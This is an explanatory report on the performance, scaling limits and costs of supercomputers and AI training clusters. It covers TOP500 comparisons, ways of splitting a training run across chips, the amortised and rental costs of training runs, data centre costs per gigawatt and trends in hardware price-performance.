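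The comparison also depends on the date of each measurement. In the June 2025 TOP500 list, El Capitan had 9.5 times Tuolumne's cores and 8.4 times its speed, a relative efficiency of 88 per cent. By November, El Capitan's score had risen by 3.8 per cent with 2.7 per cent more cores, so part of the gain came from better use of each core.

Tuning can have a much larger effect than this. The score of Frontier, an American supercomputer with an older design, rose by 12 per cent in 2024 with only 4 per cent more cores, according to TOP500's *El Capitan achieves top spot, Frontier and Aurora follow behind*. Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new Top500 list* (2024) reported that single racks of El Capitan, Tuolumne and rzAdams each scored 19.65 petaflop/s in June 2024. El Capitan has 87 racks, according to Ferreira, so at that speed they would have reached 1,710 petaflop/s with no losses.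 The full machine later scored 1,742, more than perfect efficiency would allow, so the single racks must have been running below their potential.

El Capitan also drew about 10 per cent less power per core than Tuolumne during the test, nearly the same as its 11 per cent shortfall in speed. Its chips may have used less power because they were waiting for data, or they may have been slower because they were running at lower power. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which, so communication may not account for all of the shortfall in speed.

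How much speed per core is lost as a machine grows also varies with the task. HPE has a small machine of the same design as El Capitan, with 129,024 cores, and TOP500 lists both an HPL and an HPCG score for it. El Capitan in its June 2025 form reached 83 per cent of the small machine's speed per core on HPL, but only 73 per cent on HPCG. One likely reason is that HPCG repeatedly adds up results from the entire machine, which takes longer with more processors.

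### Splitting a training run

In each step of training a language model, a batch of text passes through the model's layers one after another. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by matrices of parameters. The program compares the model's predictions with the actual text, then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change. These changes form the gradient, which the program applies before starting the next step with new text. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide this work.

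In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch. The copies then sum their gradients so that they all apply the same update to their parameters. With N copies, each must receive 2(N − 1)/N numbers per parameter, which is close to two when N is large.

One chip can't hold a large model. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form, about ten times the memory of an H100. In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold a slice of every matrix and calculate part of each result. They must combine these partial results after nearly every multiplication, so developers usually keep the slices inside one server, where the connections are fastest.

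Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. It needs less communication, but the later chips have nothing to do until the earlier ones have finished. To shorten the wait, the program cuts the batch into m smaller pieces and sends them through one after another. With P stages, the share of time that chips spend idle is

(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

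With ten stages and a single piece, chips are idle 90 per cent of the time. With 90 pieces, this falls to 9 per cent. A newer schedule can remove the idle time by postponing some calculations to times when a chip would otherwise be idle.

Expert parallelism applies to sparse models, in which each token (a piece of text) uses only some of the parameters. The model contains many blocks called experts, which sit on different chips, and the program sends each token to the right expert.

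Large runs combine these methods. For example, 16,384 chips could hold 128 copies of a model, with each copy split into 16 pipeline stages and each stage sliced across eight chips.

### Communication, batch size and delay

Splitting work among more chips gives each chip a smaller piece, which it processes less efficiently. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. To sustain that rate, it has to multiply matrices with at least about 900 rows and columns. If the matrices are much smaller, the arithmetic units wait for data. Communication between chips causes a similar problem, because smaller pieces require each chip to exchange more data relative to the arithmetic it does.

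The developer could give every chip more to do by enlarging the batch, but bigger batches bring diminishing returns. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction, and more text makes it more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, extra text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues conjectured in 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B/b)

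Here b is the batch size and B measures the noise. When b equals B, a step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger makes 91 per cent of it, so ten times the computation gives only 1.8 times the progress. The curve has the same shape as Amdahl's law, with training steps as the serial part.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100 servers to find how large a run can get before these problems push utilisation below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain. The limit was about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for ordinary models, which use all their parameters to process every token, and about 7 × 10^28 FLOP for sparse models. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a three-month run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 6.4 million H100s. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of that number.

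Beyond this point, a bigger cluster would still be faster, but its speed would grow more slowly than its size. Where the network's capacity is the limit, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would then give 4.6 to 5.6 times the speed, so k would be about 0.7.

Delays limit how much computation a training run can do in a given time, however many chips it uses. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes several microseconds on a chip, and sending a message takes about as long, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for the two together. A model with 100 layers needs at least 400 multiplications in sequence for each step, two per layer on the way forward and two on the way back. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which limits a three-month run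 to about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model could train on about 9 × 10^15 tokens. With the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would have about 4.4 × 10^14 parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training run would use about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

These limits are calculated, because testing them would take millions of chips. Some assumptions make them too high, such as that chips never fail and that every expert receives an equal amount of work. The assumption about batch size could make them far too low. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute, so a run a thousand times larger could use a batch only about three times as big. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, which would allow a batch ten times as big. DeepSeek's rule would raise the limit from 2 ×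 10^28 to 3 × 10^33, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. Better networks make less difference, since connecting all the chips at the speed of the links inside a server would raise the limit only to 4 × 10^29.

### Failures in large clusters

Failures are frequent in a run that uses 100,000 chips, even if each chip rarely fails. Suppose that each chip, along with its cables and its share of the server, fails once every six years on average. A cluster of 16,384 chips would have a failure about every three hours, a cluster of 100,000 every half hour, and a cluster of a million every three minutes.

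Since every step needs results from all the chips, one failure can stop the whole run. Operators then replace the broken part, load the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. If each failure takes up ten minutes, the cluster of 16,384 loses about 5 per cent of its time, the cluster of 100,000 loses about a third, and the cluster of a million would make almost no progress. Operators can reduce the loss by saving the model more often, keeping spare servers running, or letting the healthy copies of the model continue while one copy recovers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think failures among a million chips would be difficult but probably manageable.

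Totals in H100-equivalents do not account for these losses. No AI data centre with 100,000 or more chips is among the ten fastest machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list. The only H100 machine in the top ten is Microsoft's Eagle, which reached 561 petaflop/s, or 66 per cent of its peak.

### Training at several sites

In November 2026 the 96 largest known AI data centres had the combined computing power of 15.8 million H100s, according to ITPro. Colossus 2, the largest, had about a tenth of this. A developer who wanted much more computing power than Colossus 2 had for one training run would have to connect several sites, and the best way to divide the work would depend on how far apart they were.

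Suppose Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, with half the chips at each. With batches of 4 million tokens, the 67-day run would have had about 3.9 million steps, each lasting 1.5 seconds. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If Meta had split each matrix across the two sites, the chips would have had to exchange partial results about four times per layer. For a model with 100 layers, signal travel alone would take two seconds per step, longer than the arithmetic.

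Data parallelism works much better over this distance. Each site would hold complete copies of the model and exchange gradients with the other once per step, so the signals' travel time would hardly matter. Each site would have to receive one number per parameter, or 810 gigabytes, every 1.5 seconds. That is about 540 gigabytes per second, compared with the 400 that a single server with eight H100s can receive over its network connections. This rate is low by the cluster's standards, but the link would have to sustain it over 1,000 kilometres. The sites could exchange gradients less often, but each would then work longer with parameters that lacked the other's latest changes.

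## What supercomputers and training runs cost

Published costs for the same computer can differ by a factor of three, depending on what they cover. The lowest figure is usually for the chips alone. Higher figures may include the servers, network and storage, a building with cooling and a large electricity supply, and a link between data centres if the computer spans two. If the machine has a new design, developing the chips and writing software for them also costs money. Electricity, repairs and staff add to the cost every year.

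### Frontier

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2022. Epoch AI, which tracks the cost of computing hardware, lists its reported cost as $200 million, but most other accounts say about $600 million. The larger number comes from the US Department of Energy's contract with the manufacturer, Cray. *Exascale system expected to be world's most powerful computer* (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2019) put the contract at more than $600 million "for the system and technology development". According to Oak Ridge Today, the contract also covered a centre of excellence, several early-delivery systems and several years of support.

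The $600 million covers a good deal besides the machine, but the United States spent more than that to get Frontier. The project also drew on a decade of earlier Department of Energy investment in technology for exascale machines, which can do 10^18 operations per second (TechPowerUp, 2019). The $600 million also excludes electricity. Frontier draws about 21 megawatts, which would cost roughly $13 million a year at $70 per megawatt-hour.

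The $200 million looks low even for the hardware. Frontier has 37,888 AMD graphics chips, so that is about $5,300 per chip, including its share of the other processors, the network and the storage. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a 2022 price of $12,500 for Nvidia's A100, a rival chip of about the same age, without any of these. A national laboratory that orders years ahead may get a large discount, but a gap this wide suggests that the $200 million leaves out part of the machine. The installed hardware probably cost between the two figures.

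Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus used more than $7 billion of hardware in June 2025. That is 35 times the lower figure for Frontier's cost and 12 times the higher one, so any estimate of how fast supercomputer costs grow depends on which figure is used.

### Fugaku

The billion dollars associated with Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer that held the speed record before Frontier, paid for a development programme that included application software as well as the machine. The final evaluation by Japan's science ministry (MEXT), *情報科学技術に関する研究開発課題の事後評価結果* (2022), gives the total as ¥107.8 billion of public money over the financial years 2014 to 2020. The ministry budgeted ¥12.3 billion for developing the machine in the first four years and another ¥83.8 billion from 2018 to 2020, when manufacture was also under way. Application software, for purposes such as drug design and earthquake simulation,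 took about ¥11.5 billion.

The development money paid for a new processor, the A64FX, which the designers moved to a more advanced manufacturing process partway through the project. A second Fugaku could have reused the design. At the same manufacturing prices, it would have cost at most about ¥84 billion, and probably less, because some of the later money was also spent on development.

The total should include software if it is meant to show what the scientific results cost, though software can be left out when pricing only the arithmetic. Fugaku's peak speed is 47.5 times that of its predecessor, the K computer, but nine programs that MEXT chose for the project ran 58 times as fast on average. The ministry credits this speedup to the joint design of the hardware and the programs.

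The total also excludes the cost of a building and of running the machine. Fugaku stands in the building in Kobe that housed the K computer, so the programme didn't need a new one, and its running costs come from a separate budget. MEXT's budget paper *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」及び革新的ハイパフォーマンス・コンピューティング・インフラ（HPCI）の運営* (2021) lists ¥15.3 billion and ¥16.0 billion for operating Fugaku and related work in successive years. At that rate, seven years of operation cost about as much as the whole development programme.

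Converting costs to dollars can also mislead. Fugaku's ¥107.8 billion was worth about $1 billion at the 2020 exchange rate. Japan is now developing a successor, FugakuNEXT, with a budget of more than ¥110 billion, which Tom's Hardware converts to $740 million. The new programme appears to be a quarter cheaper in dollars, though its budget in yen is slightly larger.

### How to charge a cluster to one training run

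AI developers seldom buy a cluster for a single training run. They use the chips for other work before and after, so only a share of the chips' price should count toward the cost of one model. Cottier and colleagues worked out this share for the most compute-intensive models released up to the end of 2023.

Their first step is the acquisition cost, which is what it costs to buy all the hardware the run uses. They start from the price of a chip and add the rest of the server. For three generations of Nvidia chips, a complete server cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as the eight chips inside it. They then assume that the network between servers makes up 19 per cent of the cluster's cost, which means multiplying the server cost by 1/0.81, or about 1.23. For an A100 at its 2020 price, this gives

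$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600

The installed hardware thus costs about twice as much as the chip. Google's TPUs are harder to price because Google doesn't sell them. Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from the price of a GPU with equivalent performance. For the TPU v4, these estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, and the researchers used the geometric mean, $5,200.

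The second step is depreciation. A chip loses value mainly because newer chips do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues use an estimate that GPUs gain 0.14 orders of magnitude in speed per dollar each year, a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38. After a year, a buyer can get the old chip's speed from new hardware for 1/1.38 of the original price, so the old chip is worth about 72 per cent of what it cost. In general,

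value after t years = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14t)

The third step is to charge the run for the value the chips lose while it lasts. A chip starts by losing value at a rate of 0.14 × ln 10, or about 32 per cent, a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

This straight-line approximation to a curve gives a loss of 32 per cent for a year-long run, instead of the correct 28, but the error is tiny for a run of a few months. It requires only the total chip-hours, which an outsider can often estimate by dividing the training compute by the speed the chips achieved. Developers publish the number of chips and the length of a run less often.

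The last step in estimating the cost of the final training run is to add electricity. Servers rarely draw their full rated power, so Cottier and colleagues assume 75 per cent of the rating for GPUs and 43 per cent for TPUs. They add 10 to 25 per cent for cooling and losses in power distribution, then multiply by the chip-hours and the industrial price of electricity.

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most expensive publicly announced model in the data. Its hardware cost about $800 million to acquire, and the training run used up $40 million of hardware value and electricity, or 5 per cent of that amount. The formula gives a similar share. Two-year-old chips have 52 per cent of their value left, and a three-month run uses up 8 per cent of that, which is 4 per cent of the original price before electricity.

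The same three-month run on new chips would cost almost twice as much, although it would produce the same model. The method assigns the chips' early loss of value to whatever they were doing at the time, and if they were idle, no run's cost includes it. The amortised costs of all the models trained on a cluster can therefore add up to much less than its owner paid for it.

On average, the AI chips made up 44 per cent of the amortised cost of the final run, the rest of the server 29 per cent, the network 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent.

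### Staff and experiments

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development process for four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They multiplied the computation of the final training run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, to account for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and later adjustments. This raises the estimated hardware cost of GPT-4 to about $90 million.

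The staff costs are estimates based on the lists of contributors that developers publish with their models. The time each person spent on a project had to be guessed, and for most models the assumed median was 20 per cent of a full-time job. Median pay, including company shares, was $330,000 a year. On these estimates, staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost, hardware 47 to 64 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. Without the shares, the staff portion falls to 19 to 33 per cent.

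The top of the staff range is the figure for Gemini Ultra, which Cottier and colleagues think is unusually high. Google gets its own chips cheaply, so other costs make up a larger share of the total, and many of the 941 listed contributors may have done very little. The staff estimates are the least certain part of the model, but they show that counting only chips and electricity can miss a third or more of the cost.

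### Rental prices

A simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company. Cottier and colleagues used the price for a three-year commitment, even for shorter runs, because quotes they requested showed that large customers can pay far less than the advertised rates. The results were still about twice the amortised costs on average. A cloud company has to recover the cost of its buildings, staff and unrented hours, and it also wants a profit.

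Few developers publish both their hardware and their costs, so there are hardly any tests of either method. The training log of OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gives $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. This test favours the rental method because the log's hourly charge is close to a rental bill. For BLOOM, a language model from an international research project, Cottier and colleagues estimated the real cost of the final run at about $1.2 million, based on the project's budget and the final run's share of the project's energy use. The rental estimate was too high, at $2 million, and the amortised one too low, at $0.8 to $0.9 million.

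Errors of this size are normal for the method. Cottier and colleagues give a 90 per cent range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for the amortised cost of models trained on GPUs, so GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, could have cost from $12 million to $160 million. The estimate of acquisition cost depends on fewer guesses and should be right to within a factor of two.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change it. Across 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, the amortised cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raised the amortised rate to about 3, so the result does depend on the guesses about Google's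 chips. If costs grow from GPT-4's at 2.4 times a year, a final training run would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027.

These findings date from 2024, and their data end in 2023. Some signs at the time suggested that the trend might underestimate costs. Cottier and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year.

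### A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak. The run needs

5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 347 million chip-hours

which takes 145 days on 100,000 chips. Suppose also that the installed hardware costs $35,000 per chip and lasts four years, that electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour, and that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour. (These are round assumptions.) For power, allow 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The H100 alone has a rating of only 0.7 kilowatts, but Epoch AI adds the rest of the server, the equipment that connects servers, and the building's cooling and lighting when it calculates the total. The costs are then

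acquisition: 100,000 × $35,000 = $3.5 billion

amortised hardware: $3.5 billion × 145 days / 4 years ≈ $350 million

electricity: 347 million hours × 1.5 kW × $0.07 per kWh ≈ $36 million

rental: 347 million hours × $2 ≈ $700 million

If nobody had 100,000 chips to rent out, only a developer that could raise the $3.5 billion acquisition cost up front could attempt the run. It would need the full amount even if the run used only a small part of the hardware's life.

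A company that already owns the cluster and can keep it busy afterwards uses up about $385 million of hardware and electricity in training the model. It would compare this sum with the income it expects from the model. But if the company could rent its chips to someone else, training the model means giving up $700 million in rent. When chips are scarce, the rental price is therefore a better measure of the run's cost, even for an owner.

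A developer with no chips pays the rental price. Buying a chip for $35,000 saves $2 an hour in rent but adds about 10 cents an hour in electricity, so buying becomes cheaper than renting after roughly 18,500 hours, or just over two years of continuous use. The owner's building, staff and interest payments lengthen this period.

Cottier and colleagues leave out interest, as does the calculation above. If the buyer borrows the $3.5 billion at 8 per cent and repays it in equal instalments over four years, the yearly cost is 30 per cent of the purchase price instead of 25 per cent. The run's share of the hardware cost then rises from $350 million to about $420 million.

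The estimate depends most on assumptions about how long the chips last and how much useful work they do. The table shows hardware costs in millions of dollars for different values of each, excluding interest and electricity.

| Useful FLOP/s per chip | Days on 100,000 chips | Three-year life | Four-year life | Six-year life | Rental at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^14 | 193 | 617 | 462 | 308 | 926 |
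| 4 × 10^14 | 145 | 462 | 347 | 231 | 694 |
| 5 × 10^14 | 116 | 370 | 277 | 185 | 556 |

The amount of arithmetic is the same in every row, but the amortised cost varies from $185 million to $617 million. Better utilisation lowers every cost except the purchase of the cluster. A longer chip life helps only the owner, and only if a six-year-old chip can still be used profitably. Newer chips may do so much more with the same electricity and floor space that the owner replaces the old ones while they still work.

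Under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation curve, the hardware for this run costs about $450 million if the chips are new and $235 million if they are two years old. The figure for new chips is higher than the $350 million from an even charge over four years because the curve puts more of the loss in the early years.

The price of hardware could also be much higher or lower than $35,000 per chip. With Cottier and colleagues' mark-ups for servers and networks, that figure implies a price of about $17,000 for the bare chip. Doubling the bare chip's price would double the acquisition and amortised costs. Newer chips provide computing power at a lower price. Epoch AI puts the hardware cost of a planned Oracle cluster of 131,072 Nvidia B200s at $6.6 billion. That is about $50,000 per chip, or about $22,000 per H100-equivalent, because each B200 has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s. At that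 price, with the same utilisation and four-year amortisation period, the amortised hardware cost of the run would fall to about $220 million.

### What headline figures leave out

A cost such as $40 million for GPT-4 covers only the final training run. Developers first use a lot of computation on smaller models to choose the design and settings of the large one. According to Cottier and colleagues, smaller models accounted for at least 14 per cent of the total computation for GPT-3 and about 63 per cent for BLOOM. OPT-175B's developers estimated the project's total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.

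In the worked example, a factor of 2.2 raises the cost from $385 million to about $850 million, and the full range of 1.2 to 4 gives $460 million to $1.5 billion. If the developer had to abandon the full-size run halfway through and start again, the first attempt would add about $190 million. The experiments factor comes from models released between 2020 and 2022, so it may be wrong for runs of this size. A developer can't afford many experiments that each cost a large fraction of $385 million, but it has more reason to test the design carefully before starting.

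Staff would add a similar amount. At the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assume, employing a thousand people full time for a year costs $330 million.

Their model excludes the cost of acquiring training data and the cost of the data centre apart from its servers and network, and they say both could be significant. It also excludes serving the finished model to users. Serving takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with six in training, because the program doesn't have to work backwards through the layers. Serving has therefore needed as much arithmetic as the training run once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a model with about 2 trillion parameters trained on 41 trillion tokens, and serving would match the training run after about 120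 trillion tokens. A popular service could process that many within months, and chips used for serving usually achieve lower utilisation than chips used for training.

### A gigawatt of data centre

AI companies now announce the size of new sites in gigawatts of power (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts), so analysts estimate the cost per gigawatt. These estimates are the newest evidence on the overall cost of computing capacity, and they also depend on which costs they include.

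Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a frontier data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, construction, and electrical and mechanical equipment. A site also needs power for cooling and other overheads, so it usually uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment alone. Dividing $44 billion by 1.3 gives about $34 billion per gigawatt of total power, though Epoch AI puts the typical figure closer to $30 billion.

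The brokerage firm Bernstein estimated the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It started from the $5.9 million cost of one rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, which holds 72 chips. The computing hardware accounts for $3.4 million of that, and the physical infrastructure around it for $2.5 million. At this price, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, which leaves 169 kilowatts for each one. That is 1.3 times the roughly 130 kilowatts the rack itself draws, so Bernstein seems to have counted the power of the whole site. If so, its estimate agrees well with Epoch AI's.

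Nvidia has given a much higher figure of $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt, but Bernstein thinks the company was probably looking ahead to future generations of chips. Broadcom and AMD have spoken of roughly $15 to $20 billion per gigawatt, but this is the business they see for suppliers like themselves and doesn't include the rest of the site. Comparing $15 billion with $60 billion would therefore probably mean comparing some of the parts of today's data centre with the whole of a future one.

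Bernstein's $5.9 million rack works out to $82,000 for each of its 72 chips, and each chip can do about as many 8-bit operations per second as 2.5 H100s. One H100-equivalent therefore costs about $33,000, including its building and power equipment. The worked run used a price of $35,000 per H100 for the hardware alone. Its 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts, so at $14 billion per gigawatt, a site for them would add around $2 billion to the cluster's $3.5 billion cost.

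Epoch AI has also modelled what it costs per year to own and run a gigawatt of computing equipment in the United States. The total is about $8.5 billion, which includes interest, maintenance, staff and taxes as well as the hardware, building and electricity. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in this model, somewhat more than in the worked run. The equipment uses 71 per cent of its rated power on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent, so the yearly electricity bill is

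1,000 MW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh ≈ $590 million

or about 7 per cent of the total. The life of the hardware matters far more. If it lasts only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion, and if it lasts seven, it falls to about $7 billion.

Delays are also expensive, because hardware left idle until it gets an electricity connection loses value without earning anything. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and considers energy prices a secondary factor. By Epoch AI's figures, $500 million would pay for more than eight years of electricity at such a site.

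An earlier version of Epoch AI's model, based on H100 servers, gave a yearly cost of $10.8 million per megawatt. The training run in the worked example would use about 150 megawatts for 145 days, so its share would be about $640 million, or $1.85 per chip-hour. That is much closer to the rental cost of $700 million than to the amortised cost of $385 million. Most of the gap between owning and renting therefore comes from buildings, interest and other costs that the simple calculation left out, rather than from the rental company's profit.

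Under the newer model, one of the largest runs could now cost about $2.8 billion, before experiments and research staff. That is four months' share of the yearly cost of a site with a gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it used for the run. The trend that Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 reaches only about $1 billion at the start of 2027, although their method leaves out the building and interest. A $1 billion run could use the full site for only about six weeks.

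## Separating cheaper hardware from higher spending

To separate the contributions of higher spending and cheaper hardware to growth in computing capacity, an analyst has to measure price-performance. Published estimates of its growth range from about 15 per cent to about 100 per cent a year. Some of this spread reflects real changes in the pace of progress, and some comes from differences in which prices and speeds analysts use.

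### Choosing a price

Most AI chips have no single list price. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of large orders. It uses $30,000 for the H100 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought 25 per cent more computing at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, although the chip was the same. With a fixed price of $30,000, the gain would have been about 8 per cent, all from inflation.

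Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times as much computing per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Nvidia's GB300 provides 2.3 times as much, but its price includes the chip designer's profit, which Google's cost leaves out. If Google sold the v6e at twice its cost, most of the gap between the two would disappear.

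The result also depends on whether the analyst tracks the best chip on the market, which better shows what manufacturers can make, or the average purchase, which better shows how much capacity buyers' spending has produced. The v6e entered use in the third quarter of 2024, and no chip in Epoch AI's data had beaten its price-performance by the end of 2025, so a series based on the best chip would show almost no progress in 2025. But the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 91 per cent more computing in 2025 than in 2024, because most buyers were only then moving to newer chips.

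Inflation makes little difference over a few years. Epoch AI puts growth since 2023 at 49 per cent a year after adjusting for inflation and 45 per cent before. Inflation matters more over 60 years, because prices that rise by 3 per cent a year increase almost sixfold in that time.

### Choosing a speed

The choice of numerical precision can change the measured growth rate far more than inflation does. In *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*, the research group AI Impacts estimated that, at recent rates, GPUs would become ten times cheaper per FLOP/s in 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. These times correspond to growth in FLOP/s per dollar of 14, 26 and 58 per cent a year.

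To speed up neural networks, manufacturers added circuits that do many low-precision multiplications at once. Epoch AI's 2023 study *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated from limited data that 16-bit arithmetic on these circuits was roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. AI developers who switched to them got a large one-off gain, but scientists whose programs needed 32-bit arithmetic did not.

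Our World in Data's chart of GPU price-performance uses 32-bit speed throughout, which keeps the comparison consistent but misses much of the gain for AI. Epoch AI counts bit-operations instead. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score in both formats, so changing the format doesn't raise the score by itself.

Both series use manufacturers' specified peak speeds and the purchase price of a chip, excluding electricity. If newer chips reach a smaller share of their peak than older ones did, the series overstate what buyers gained. If newer chips use less electricity per operation, the series leave out part of the saving.

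### From hand calculation to graphics chips

The economist William Nordhaus compiled one of the longest records of computing progress in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers hand calculation, mechanical calculators and electronic computers. He found that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. If nearly all the improvement came in the six decades after the war, performance grew by an average of 60 to 70 per cent a year over that period.

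In *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), AI Impacts estimated that computing per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous quarter of a century, or about 78 per cent a year. Its later post *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found much slower progress between 2011 and 2017. Computing per dollar on the cheapest hardware for 32-bit arithmetic was growing by 15 to 26 per cent a year, a rate that would take 10 to 16 years to give a tenfold gain.

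The slowdown affected anyone buying 32-bit arithmetic, but AI developers were about to benefit from the new low-precision circuits. A single rate for computing per dollar in the late 2010s therefore fits some buyers much better than others.

### The uneven rise since 2023

To find the average price-performance in each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold by the total amount buyers paid for them. Popular chips therefore count for more than rare ones.

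Price-performance has grown by an average of 49 per cent a year since 2023, but very unevenly. It rose by only 6 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. A tenfold gain would take about 40 years at the earlier rate and 3.3 years at the later one.

The average stayed nearly flat because most spending went to similar chips until a better generation became available. The H100 and the closely related H200 made up 86 per cent of spending in the last quarter of 2023. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, accounted for 20 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 and 79 per cent a year later.

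Export controls also affected average price-performance. Chinese customers couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips, so Nvidia sold them a slowed-down one, the H20, which provided only about a third as much computing per dollar as an H100. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20 in the first quarter of 2025, and without those sales the average for that quarter would have been 9 per cent higher. H20 sales had ended by the last quarter of the year, so some of the improvement during 2025 came from the H20 dropping out of the average.

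### Splitting growth with logarithms

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 machines for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They fitted growth rates to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. The total 16-bit speed of the chips in these machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the inflation-adjusted cost of their hardware grew by a factor of 1.9 a year.

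Since capacity is spending times price-performance, the FLOP/s per dollar must have grown by 2.5/1.9, or about 1.32 times a year. In percentages, spending rose by 90 per cent and price-performance by 32 per cent, which add up to 122, while capacity rose by 150. The missing 28 points come from the two changes together, because the additional dollars also bought better hardware. Logarithms avoid the problem of deciding which cause should get those points, because they turn multiplication into addition:

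ln 2.5 = ln 1.9 + ln 1.32

0.92 = 0.64 + 0.28

share of growth from spending = 0.64 / 0.92 ≈ 70 per cent

Over six years, growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies capacity by 244. If buyers had increased their spending just as much but price-performance had stayed at its 2019 level, capacity would have grown 47-fold. If spending had stayed constant while hardware improved, capacity would have grown about fivefold.

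The 70 per cent depends on uncertain costs. Pilz and colleagues give a 90 per cent interval of 1.8 to 2.1 for the yearly growth in cost, which puts the share from spending between 64 and 81 per cent if capacity growth was exactly 2.5. They also expect one in ten of their individual cost figures to be wrong by more than a factor of three. An error that affects all the machines equally wouldn't change the growth rate, but most of the capacity belonged to governments and universities in 2019 and to companies in 2025. Pilz and colleagues use reported costs where they exist, and think public projects often get larger discounts. If the costs for 2019 were half what a company would have paid, correcting for this would reduce the growth in cost to about 1.7 times a year and the share from spending to 57 per cent.

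A comparison of public and private machines also suggests that budgets matter. From 2019 to 2025, the leading company machines became 2.7 times as fast each year, while the leading government and university machines became 1.9 times as fast. Both groups could buy from the same chipmakers, so better technology alone can't explain the gap. In March 2025, El Capitan, the largest public machine in the data, had 22 per cent of the 16-bit capacity of xAI's Colossus.

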